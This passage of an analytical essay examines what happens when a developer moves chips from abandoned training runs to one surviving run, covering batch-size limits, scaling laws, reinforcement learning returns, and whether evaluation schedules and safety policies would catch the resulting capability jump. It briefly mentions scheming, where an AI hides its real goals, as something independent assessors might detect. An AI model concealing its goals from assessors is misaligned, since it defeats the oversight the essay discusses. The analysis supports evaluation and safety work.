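$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

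A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data. With ten times the chips and ten times the batch, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and uses 11 times the minimum data. If the time per step stays constant, the run finishes $2/1.1 \approx 1.8$ times as fast, close to the limit of twice as fast with unlimited chips, but it uses $11/2 = 5.5$ times as much data.

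A run that starts at a tenth of the critical size does much better. It goes from 11 times the minimum steps to twice the minimum, so it finishes 5.5 times sooner and uses 1.8 times the data. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points, and for a reallocation factor of 2.5, the rough ceiling for GPT-4.5:

| Batch before the move, relative to critical | 2.5 times the chips: speed-up | Data used | 10 times the chips: speed-up | Data used |
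|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that their derivation makes many unfounded assumptions, but its predictions were reasonably accurate on eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2. The formula is useful here only if someone has measured the critical batch size for current language models, because none of the models they tested resembled those.

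### Where the limit lies for language models

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. It barely changed when they made the model bigger but kept the amount of data the same, and rose steadily when they trained a model of fixed size for longer. In their fit for a 302-million-parameter model, ten times the data roughly triples the critical batch size.

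In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with hundreds of models, and found that the 2018 formula fits language models fairly well except at very small batch sizes. They also found that making the batch too large raises the loss. A 610-million-parameter model had its lowest loss, 2.563, with 252 sequences of text per batch. With the same total data, the loss was 2.637 at eight times that batch size and 2.891 at 32 times, even though the researchers had retuned the weight decay for each batch size.

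An eightfold increase in batch size can also leave the loss almost unchanged. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model was trained on 10.4 billion tokens, and its loss with 2 million tokens per batch differed by at most 0.004 from its loss with 256,000. Every batch size in that test was below the critical batch size, so the two results are compatible.

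The critical batch size also changes during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this directly on OLMo, a family of open models. They continued training from checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice during training. It finished with a slightly lower loss than the original model after 43% fewer steps.

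This helps a developer that moves chips on day 20, because by then the run can use a bigger batch than it could on day 1. The same method would let the developer test several batch sizes using little compute before committing all the freed chips.

Later work has found faults in the 2018 formula, some of which make it too pessimistic. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied the now common schedule in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. Small batches needed less data at first, as the formula predicts, but once the loss was low enough, larger batches needed less. Raising the batch size in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens worked better than keeping it at 4 million. But their replacement formula still has a minimum number of steps, which limits how much sooner a run can finish.

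Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out another fault. The 2018 formula implies that the most data-efficient batch is a single example, whereas in practice the best batch size grows with the amount of data. He gives batch size and steps separate terms in the loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{K^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ the batch size in tokens and $K$ the number of steps. The other letters are constants fitted to training runs ($E$ and $B$ no longer mean examples and batch size). More chips shrink the batch term, but only more steps shrink the step term. His fit implies that, at the best batch size, the batch term makes up about 57% of the error due to limited training data. So a run at that batch size could remove just over half of that error if it got unlimited chips but no extra steps.

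#### A large run

K2-Horizon's largest model is a rough test case at a more realistic size. It processed about 32 million tokens per step (8 billion every 250 steps) and 15.1 trillion in total. For that much data, Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch size of 36 million tokens. They define "critical" as the point where a run needs 20% more data than it would with perfect scaling, a stricter standard than the doubling used in 2018. By the 2018 definition, the critical batch size would be about five times larger, or 180 million tokens, so the K2 run's batch size was roughly 18% of it.

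From there, ten times the chips would make the run about 4.2 times as fast, and 2.5 times the chips would make it about 2.0 times as fast. This is a big extrapolation, because the longest runs behind the fit used only about 25 billion tokens, about 1/600 as many as K2-Horizon. Still, it suggests that a large run can use a modest number of extra chips well but would waste more than half of a tenfold increase.

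A much bigger batch can achieve little. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes two runs of a 20-billion-parameter model on the Aurora supercomputer. One had used 605 billion tokens in 6,010 steps, and the other had used 159 billion in 6,301 steps. Both had reached a loss of 2.44, so the first run had gained almost nothing from processing about four times as many tokens per step. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and both runs were at an early stage, when the critical batch size is low.

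A better optimizer could move the limit. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the Muon optimizer needed less data than the standard AdamW to reach the same loss, and kept its advantage at very large batch sizes. But switching to Muon in the middle of a run isn't safe. Foreman shows training with Muon diverging after about 1.1 trillion tokens on a 2-billion-parameter model.

Even with the same optimizer, a sudden change in batch size needs care. Merrill and colleagues raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size and expected the loss to spike temporarily. Foreman warns against extrapolating a learning rate tuned on small batches to a batch 100 times larger. When his team scaled the learning rate in proportion to batch size for an 80-billion-parameter model, training broke down at step 7 instead of step 29.

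#### What finishing sooner is worth

In the original example, the run gets ten times the chips on day 20 and, with perfect scaling, finishes on day 28 instead of day 100. It finishes on about day 39 if its batch size started at 18% of the critical batch size, and on day 64 if it was already at the critical size. With 2.5 times the chips, the last two dates become day 59 and day 76.

So finishing sooner puts the developer about three and a half weeks to two months ahead in these cases. More chips could never extend that lead beyond 80 days, so a larger jump has to come from a better model.

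### Chips in the wrong place

More chips can also shorten each training step without a bigger batch if engineers split the model itself across them. Foreman recommends this for jobs of around 2,000 machines on Aurora, where data parallelism alone would push the batch past its critical size. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work within each layer. They have to exchange results at every layer, so he advises keeping them in the same machine. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips and needs less communication, but engineers have to keep many small pieces of the batch moving through the layers so that no chip sits idle.

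Chips at another site are too far away for the first of these methods. They can most easily contribute through data parallelism, whose benefit the critical batch size limits, and even that requires a lot of communication. The largest K2 model has 375 billion parameters, so one full set of corrections in a 16-bit format is 6 trillion bits. A link that carries a trillion bits a second would take six seconds to send it, while ten thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed would do the calculations for one step in a little over one second.

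Sending corrections between sites less often would help, and one way to do that is to process much more data in each step. But the model learns less per token from these larger batches. Engineers can also compress the corrections, or let each site take several steps alone before combining the results. Either could make a second site useful, though the run would then use a method that the developer hadn't tested on it.

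These limits apply less to a developer that discards the old weights and starts a larger model. A bigger model does more calculation on every token, so it can use more chips with a smaller increase in batch size. If a new model gets ten times the compute over the same number of days, split in the standard way between more parameters and more data, its batch needs to be only about three times as large. The extra data also raises the critical batch size by about 70%, so the batch size less than doubles relative to that limit.

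### Running longer, and running out of text

A developer could try to get the same benefit without any freed chips by letting a good run continue for longer. This stops being worthwhile after a while because a run uses the methods and hardware of the time when it began. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, with a range of two to six, and that hardware gets 1.35 times better for its price. A run of $L$ years that ends on a fixed date then gives a result proportional to

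$$\frac{L}{(3 \times 1.35)^{L}}$$

which is highest at $L = 1/\ln 4.05$, or 8.6 months. (Epoch AI's own estimate is also 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2.) A longer run would lose to one that started later with better methods and chips.

A 100-day run would need 820 days to do 8.2 times its planned training on its original chips. Algorithms would have improved almost twelvefold by then. Freed chips are valuable because they let the developer do that training before its method is out of date.

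Developers may run out of training text before they run out of time. If the model's size is fixed, ten times the compute means ten times the tokens. For a model like K2-Horizon's largest, that would be 151 trillion instead of 15.1 trillion. A new model of the best size for the larger budget would need only about three times as much data, or 46 trillion tokens, which is another reason to start again with a new model.

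Abandoned runs don't leave much unused text behind, because ten runs can all train on the same 15 trillion tokens. We can't infer from their combined plans that the developer has 150 trillion. A surviving run that gets far more chips than expected might therefore have to repeat its text many times, use lower-quality text, or wait for more synthetic data. A model eventually learns less from repeated text than from new text, so the gains calculated next are too high for a developer that runs short of new text.

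### How much better the model would be

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model they trained to test it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

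$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible error.

If a developer divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power

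$$-\frac{0.3478 \times 0.3658}{0.3478 + 0.3658} \approx -0.178$$

so ten times the compute multiplies it by $10^{-0.178} \approx 0.66$, a cut of about 34%. This requires a new model with about 3.3 times as many parameters.

A training run already under way usually can't change the size of its model, so extra compute can only go toward training on more data. If the original plan was optimal, the data term makes up 48.7% of the reducible error. Training on ten times the data multiplies that term by $10^{-0.3658} \approx 0.43$, which cuts the reducible error by about 28%. A new model of the best size could achieve the same cut with 6.2 times the compute, so continuing with the old one wastes a little over a third of the tenfold compute. With 2.5 times the compute, the old model does almost as well as a new one, cutting the reducible error by 14% rather than 15%.

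A model that the developer has deliberately kept small gains much less from extra data. Companies often train small models on far more text than the amount the formula gives, because small models are cheaper to run when serving customers. For a model with 24 billion parameters, all active on every token, that is planned to train on 15 trillion tokens, only 21% of the reducible error comes from limited data. Training it on ten times as much data would cut its total reducible error by 12%.

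These percentages don't depend much on the choice of coefficients. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30% for a new model and 26% for an old one. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports another fit to the same experiments, which gives 37% and 28%.

A greater worry is that all three fits rest on the same set of fairly small models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. The largest runs today use far more compute than any of the runs used to fit the formula.

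A 34% cut lowers the loss itself by a much smaller percentage. At K2-Horizon's scale of $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the formula gives a drop from 1.94 to 1.90. That drop may change what the model can do a great deal or hardly at all, and some abilities may change more abruptly than the loss. A gain of this kind is easier to judge by how long developers would normally take to achieve it.

### Reinforcement learning

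In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which chips can do separately. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used one set of GPUs to generate attempts and another to update the model. The generators did not have to wait for every update. In the paper's tests, training worked best when the updates could get up to eight steps ahead of the model that produced the attempts.

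Distant sites could generate attempts, since they only have to receive new weights occasionally and send back text and scores. Reinforcement learning therefore suits chips scattered over several data centres better than pretraining does. McCandlish and colleagues also expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have larger critical batch sizes, because individual attempts give such noisy results. Their Dota 2 agents used batches of more than a million time steps.

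Some waiting is unavoidable, however many chips there are. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took about 7,400 training steps. Suppose each attempt took an hour, as it might for an AI agent working on a long programming task, and the model could get at most eight steps ahead of the version that began the attempt. Those steps would then need at least 925 hours, or 39 days. More chips would let the model make more attempts in each hour, but each attempt would still take an hour.

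A failed pretraining run could free up a lot of compute relative to what reinforcement learning uses. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. An abandoned pretraining run as large as R1-Zero's would therefore have supplied enough compute for about 27 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the ratio is probably much lower now.

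The effect of such an increase is much less clear than for pretraining. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies trends in AI, argued that the returns are poor. OpenAI had published a chart of o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, during reinforcement learning. The compute axis had no numbers, but Ord worked out that it covered a factor of about 100, over which the score rose from roughly 33% to 66%. In a later chart that also covered o3, scores rose from about 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold.

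At that rate, ten times the reinforcement learning adds around 15 percentage points, which is similar to the gain from letting the model think for about three times as long when answering. Ord compared this with pretraining, using two published estimates that 100 times the training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the thinking time. He concluded that matching 100 times the pretraining compute would take about a million times the reinforcement learning. If that holds for smaller increases too, ten times the reinforcement learning is equivalent to only 2.2 times the pretraining compute, and 2.5 times the reinforcement learning is equivalent to 1.4 times the pretraining compute.

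Each step in that argument is approximate, and Ord called the comparison with pretraining an educated guess. The reinforcement learning curves come only from OpenAI and cover only AIME, although Ord found that comparisons of o3 with GPT-5 on programming and science tests fitted the same pattern.

Khatri and colleagues measured the curve themselves, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R$, to

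$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R_0$ is the score at the start, $A$ the ceiling, $C$ the compute used and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

The value of extra compute depends heavily on how much the run would otherwise have used. With an exponent of 2, which is about what they found for their best recipe in one comparison, a run that stops at 0.3 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ makes 8% of its possible gain, and ten times the compute would take it to 90%. A run that stops at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ already makes 90%, and ten times the compute would add less than 10 percentage points.

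This curve is much steeper than the one Ord inferred. With an exponent of 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times as much compute, whereas Ord estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Khatri and colleagues trained small models on one set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through it several times, and tested them on held-out problems from the same set. OpenAI's charts, which Ord used, covered a far wider range of compute and much more capable models. Ord's curve is probably the better guide to a company's flagship model, but a new method on a new kind of task could well follow the steeper curve.

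Changing the method or the starting model could matter more than adding compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, different recipes had different ceilings, and doing the final layer's arithmetic in a more precise number format raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Runs with larger batches learned more slowly at first but ended up performing better, so extra chips might help a run even where they don't make it faster.

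More recent evidence suggests that most runs don't get near their ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only with far more compute than most researchers can afford. Before the plateau, a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits about as well. Both formulas predicted scores reliably in mathematics up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but less reliably in programming and planning. A developer that gave a reinforcement learning run ten times its planned compute would be going well beyond that range.

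### How many months of progress

If the training compute of the best models grows fivefold a year, a factor of 10 is equal to

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.43 \text{ years}$$

or about 17 months of growth, and a factor of 2.5 to about 7 months. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the same factors are worth about 10 and 4 months.

Neither growth rate is certain. The fivefold figure for compute is a round assumption, slightly above the fourfold growth in the earlier examples, and Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is wide. Compute growth could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed a factor of 1.4 a year to it, and that this contribution will end around 2027 as runs reach their maximum useful length. If nothing replaced it, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

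| Growth in compute | Growth from algorithms | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | none | 7 months | 17 months |
| 5 times | 2 times a year | 5 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 3 times | 4 months | 10 months |
| 5 times | 6 times | 3 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 5 months | 12 months |

The same increase equals more months of ordinary progress when that progress is slower. A developer that moves chips to one run while the industry's growth is slowing would be more months ahead of trend than one that does so during a boom, even if both trained the same model.

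These figures are for a run that has the extra chips from its first day and uses them perfectly. The next table returns to the case where the chips move on day 20 of 100, and includes the efficiency losses. The assumptions are that the run's batch size starts at 18% of the critical batch size, its original plan was optimal for its size, the developer has enough new text, and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. In the last row, the developer abandons the old weights on day 20 and trains a larger model until day 100.

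| What the developer does with the chips | Reallocation factor of 2.5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the run, with perfect scaling | 3.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Continues the run, with realistic losses | 2.5 months | 5.0 months |
| Starts a larger model, with realistic losses | 2.7 months | 8.5 months |

At a factor of 10, the losses cut the gain from continuing the old run almost in half, because its batch is too large and its model is too small. Starting again avoids most of these losses, even though it discards 20 days of training. At a factor of 2.5, the choice hardly matters, and the developer would probably prefer to keep a run that it knows is working.

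Extending the run doesn't help much either, because the trend keeps rising while the run continues. Suppose a run with 2.5 times its original chips continues until day 260, close to Epoch AI's maximum length. With perfect scaling, it would finish with 6.2 times its planned compute, worth about 8 months of progress. But it would also finish more than 5 months later than planned, so it would be less than 3 months ahead of trend, compared with 3.5 months if it had stopped on day 100.

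Under Ord's exchange rate for reinforcement learning, ten times the compute is worth about 3.4 months of general progress, and 2.5 times the compute is worth about 1.4 months, before subtracting any other losses. If the steeper curve in Khatri and colleagues' experiments applied instead, a run still near the bottom of that curve could gain far more on the tasks it was training for. Nobody has published a way to convert such a gain into months of general progress.

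## Would the gain be foreseen?

A sudden jump is measured against time rather than compute, so a model trained with several times the usual compute can produce one even if it performs exactly as a scaling law predicts. Forecasters could predict the gain from the amount of compute used in the run, but usually only the developer knows that amount.

### Smooth in compute, sudden in time

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on the distinction between compute and time. Its lead author is the same Rohin Shah who debated Ofer. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort increase. It assumes nothing about how fast capabilities will rise over time.

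If Shah and colleagues are right, a developer can test its safety methods on current models and prepare for the next few increases in scale rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI. They can accept some surprises, as long as these are rare, affect only narrow skills, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

Reallocation is an awkward case for this assumption. Their summary rules out large jumps only if compute and the other inputs increase fairly gradually, and a run that gets ten times as many chips overnight doesn't meet that condition. Their fuller definition omits the condition, so it allows a sudden jump of any size, provided that capability rises no faster than compute would predict.

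They see a significant chance of a large jump in capability in a short time if AI takes over AI research, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have jumped too. They also expect AI to do much of the safety work by then, so preparation would speed up along with capability. Moving chips to a training run doesn't speed up preparation, because the people who test the model work no faster than before.

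Besides noting that big discontinuities are rare in other technologies, they mostly cite evidence on how well researchers can forecast across differences in compute. One study predicted scores on broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another used a twentieth of the final model's compute to predict its average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point. A tenfold reallocation is within the range of both studies, but an error of 20 points could easily exceed the gain.

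Shah and colleagues also searched for tasks on which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step, and found only a few. They describe two such gains, by GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and by GPT-4 on a test that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Both gains came with roughly ten times the compute or more. Shah and colleagues point out that new models rarely have that much more compute than existing ones. This is less reassuring here, because reallocating compute from failed runs is one way a new model could get that much more.

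They also concede that a very different training method could be a discontinuous improvement, although they think this unlikely. And they concede that most studies of scaling vary only scale, whereas better post-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Both points matter for a surviving run, because a developer that kept a run for its unusual method and then gave it more chips would be changing both the method and the scale.

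### What the developer can predict

The developer knows when the chips moved and how many there were, so it can extrapolate the run's loss, but it can't just reuse the forecast it made before the move. Bergsma and colleagues' method, for example, bases the forecast on a small model, and that model no longer matches a run that will now train on ten times the data. The developer would need to train another small model on the new schedule, which would take very little of the freed compute.

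A developer could foresee a large jump even if its forecast were slightly wrong. Suppose its estimate of the reducible error is off by 5%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of 1.3, or a little over one month of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Starting a larger model on ten times the chips was worth about 8.5 months of progress, so the developer would still foresee most of the jump.

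But a 5% error may be optimistic. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that even then, small errors compound as researchers extrapolate further.

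A developer has little reason to skimp on this tuning, though it might if it is in a hurry to use its freed chips. The smallest models each trained in under an hour on one GPU, so training 256 of them would take less than 11 GPU-days.

### What outsiders can predict

Someone outside the company who extrapolates from the dates and scores of past models would underestimate the next model by the full size of the jump. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at 17 points a year from mid-2024 to mid-2025. At that rate, a jump equal to 8.5 months of progress is about 12 points.

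Public figures on chips, data centres and electricity wouldn't help much to predict the gain, because reallocation barely changes them. Outsiders can use the size of the fleet to estimate the most compute a run could receive, as in the earlier estimate that OpenAI could have given Astra's run about 3.5 times its chips. But the run could also receive no extra compute, and a range that wide is not a very useful forecast.

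Outsiders could do better with access to the run itself. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that independent assessors examine intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs. The proposal is mainly about detecting scheming, where an AI hides its real goals, but assessors who had this access during the run would probably also notice if it suddenly sped up.

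### From loss to abilities

A developer could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and large models have, so researchers couldn't predict them by extrapolating from small models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the reported cases came from the way researchers had scored the tests. The scores gave no credit for nearly right answers, so they hid gradual improvement in the probability the model assigned to the right answer. With partial credit, performance improved more smoothly as models grew.

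Suppose a task has 30 steps, the model must get every one right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of completing the task is $p^{30}$. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the chance of an error on each step to a third of what it was.

| Training compute, relative to plan | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
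|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 91% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% |

A developer that had recorded only completed tasks would have seen its two smallest models complete almost none, and might not expect a run with ten times its planned compute to complete 40%. If it had also recorded accuracy per step, it would have seen the error fall from 81% to 27% to 9%, and could have predicted the 40% quite easily.

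The result depends heavily on how fast the error per step falls. The chance of producing a whole answer correctly is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's total loss on that answer. Suppose ten times the compute cut $\ell$ by 34%, as much as it cuts the average reducible error for a new model. A success rate of $q$ would then become $q^{0.66}$, so 6% would rise to only about 15%. Under this assumption, no all-or-nothing score could gain more than about 15 percentage points, however many steps the task had. The gains in the two dramatic cases that Shah and colleagues describe were much larger, so the loss on a particular task can evidently fall much faster than the average loss, which makes the average a poor guide to any one ability.

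Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't remove the problem, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

Forum writers have argued about whether smooth curves mean smooth changes inside the model. One pointed out that language models can abruptly learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text, which greatly improves some skills but causes only a small bump in the overall loss. Another replied that in the disputed tests, the smooth gains in probability and the abrupt gains in accuracy came from the same questions, so they probably had the same cause. That seems right for those tests, but it doesn't help developers find an abrupt change in a skill they aren't measuring.

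#### Recent forecasts of particular tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On others, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and then down, showed no trend, or rose abruptly. Results also depended on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The second study used some of the same training data but a different model design and a different number of answer choices.

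Later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a formula that predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from training compute. The formula also allows for different ratios of tokens to parameters, which is useful here because a surviving run that trains the same model for longer will have an unusually high ratio.

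*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on public checkpoints of other models, that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. It does this without assuming a particular shape for the accuracy curve. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula.

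These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 39% is the share of tasks that follow a simple curve, and a program that doesn't need a simple curve may still forecast many of the others. But the average error could be two points even if a few forecasts were very wrong, and the forecast for a dangerous ability might be one of them. The method also needs a record of past accuracy, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

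A developer could also predict its surviving run's abilities from those of an existing model with the same loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. The developer could use this comparison until the run's loss fell below that of every earlier model trained on that data. It would then have no model to compare with, and the abilities that appear at those lower losses are the ones it most needs to predict. The comparison also becomes unreliable if the run uses up its planned text and the developer adds lower-quality or synthetic data.

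### Testing by compute instead of by date

Since forecasts of particular abilities can fail, the developer also has to test the model as it trains. Many teams would do this on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a week. In the original ten-run example, the surviving run has used 0.2 units of compute by day 20, where one unit is the compute originally planned for the whole run. A week later, it would have used 0.27 units without extra chips, about a third more than at the last test. With ten times the chips, it would have used 0.9 units, or 4.5 times as much as at the last test.

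The table compares four rules for the rest of that run. The developer tests the model on day 20, just before the chips move, and the run ends on day 100 with 8.2 units.

| When the developer tests | Days of later tests | Largest increase in compute without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | none before the end | 41-fold |
| Every week | 27, 34, 41 and so on | 4.5-fold |
| Each time compute grows fourfold | 26, 50 | 4-fold |
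| Each time compute doubles | 22, 26, 34, 50, 82 | 2-fold |

Testing at every doubling works well just after the move, when the run is changing fastest relative to its size. Later the tests are further apart, even though the model may by then be better than any the developer has built. If the previous best model used one unit, the run passes it on day 28, and much of the remaining training falls between two tests, on days 50 and 82.

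One forum writer therefore proposed testing more often as a run grows. In his scheme, the developer first tries a new method with far less compute than the best existing model used. Once a run has used $10^{22}$ FLOP, automatic tests come at shorter and shorter intervals. The run stops automatically if results change abruptly or if early results suggest it will far surpass the best existing model.

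K2-Horizon's largest model used about 200 times that much compute, so the threshold is out of date. A better starting point would be the compute of the developer's previous best model. If the developer in the example tested after every 25% increase in compute beyond that point, it would run nine more tests, spaced from two and a half days to about two weeks apart.

The main objection is that thorough tests take time. If they take two weeks and training continues meanwhile, the run does 1.4 units of training before the results arrive, more than its entire original plan. Anthropic once tested its models every three months and found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A reasonable compromise would be to run quick automatic tests often and pause training a few times for thorough ones. A ten-day pause would reduce the run's training by one of its 8.2 units.

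Intermediate checkpoints can also make a model look weaker than it will be, because they come before the final drop in the learning rate and before post-training. To get a fair estimate, engineers would have to copy the checkpoint, train the copy further while lowering the learning rate, and give it some post-training before testing it.

### What developers have promised

Developers used to set test intervals by compute. In the first version of its safety policy, OpenAI promised to test its leading models at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements.

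The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer includes the fourfold rule. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering released models and some used internally. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. The surviving run in the example lasts 80 days after the move, so it could start and finish its extra training between two Risk Reports.

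Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress, but reallocating compute wouldn't by itself count towards it. Anthropic would have to see or expect progress at double the usual rate and think it plausible that AI's contribution to research, rather than more compute or staff, was a substantial cause.

An earlier version of the policy also mentioned a sixfold compute safety buffer between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. In 2024 it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. A run that goes from one unit of compute to 8.2 without a test would exceed a sixfold buffer.

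Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger during development needs safeguards then, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that month, it first did smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A developer could do the same before giving a surviving run its extra chips.

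OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If this requirement applied to continuing a run on ten times as many chips, the review would come at the right moment. The requirement wouldn't cover pretraining runs, though.

OpenAI went further in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. A run that gets extra chips is still in the research stage, so adding them wouldn't by itself trigger such a review. How soon anyone noticed a jump in the model's abilities would then depend on how much the model could learn between tests.

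## What it would mean for takeoff speed

If a model arrives eight months ahead of trend, progress could continue at its old pace from a higher level, or the model could speed up later progress by helping with AI research. Moving chips between runs directly causes only the first effect.

### One step up

The compute used to train a developer's best model is the developer's total R&D compute multiplied by the share that goes to that model's training run. The total can keep growing as the developer adds chips, but the share can't go above 100%.

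Suppose a developer trains one leading model a year, its chip fleet grows fivefold a year, and the leading model normally gets a tenth of the chips. The table shows each leading model's compute relative to year 0, ignoring any compute its run used before the other runs stopped.

| Year | A tenth of the chips every year | All the chips from year 1 on | All the chips in year 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
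| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,250 | 125 |

If a developer keeps all its chips in one run, that run's compute stays ten times higher than it would have been, but from year 2 it grows fivefold a year again. The developer also has no chips left for trying other methods.

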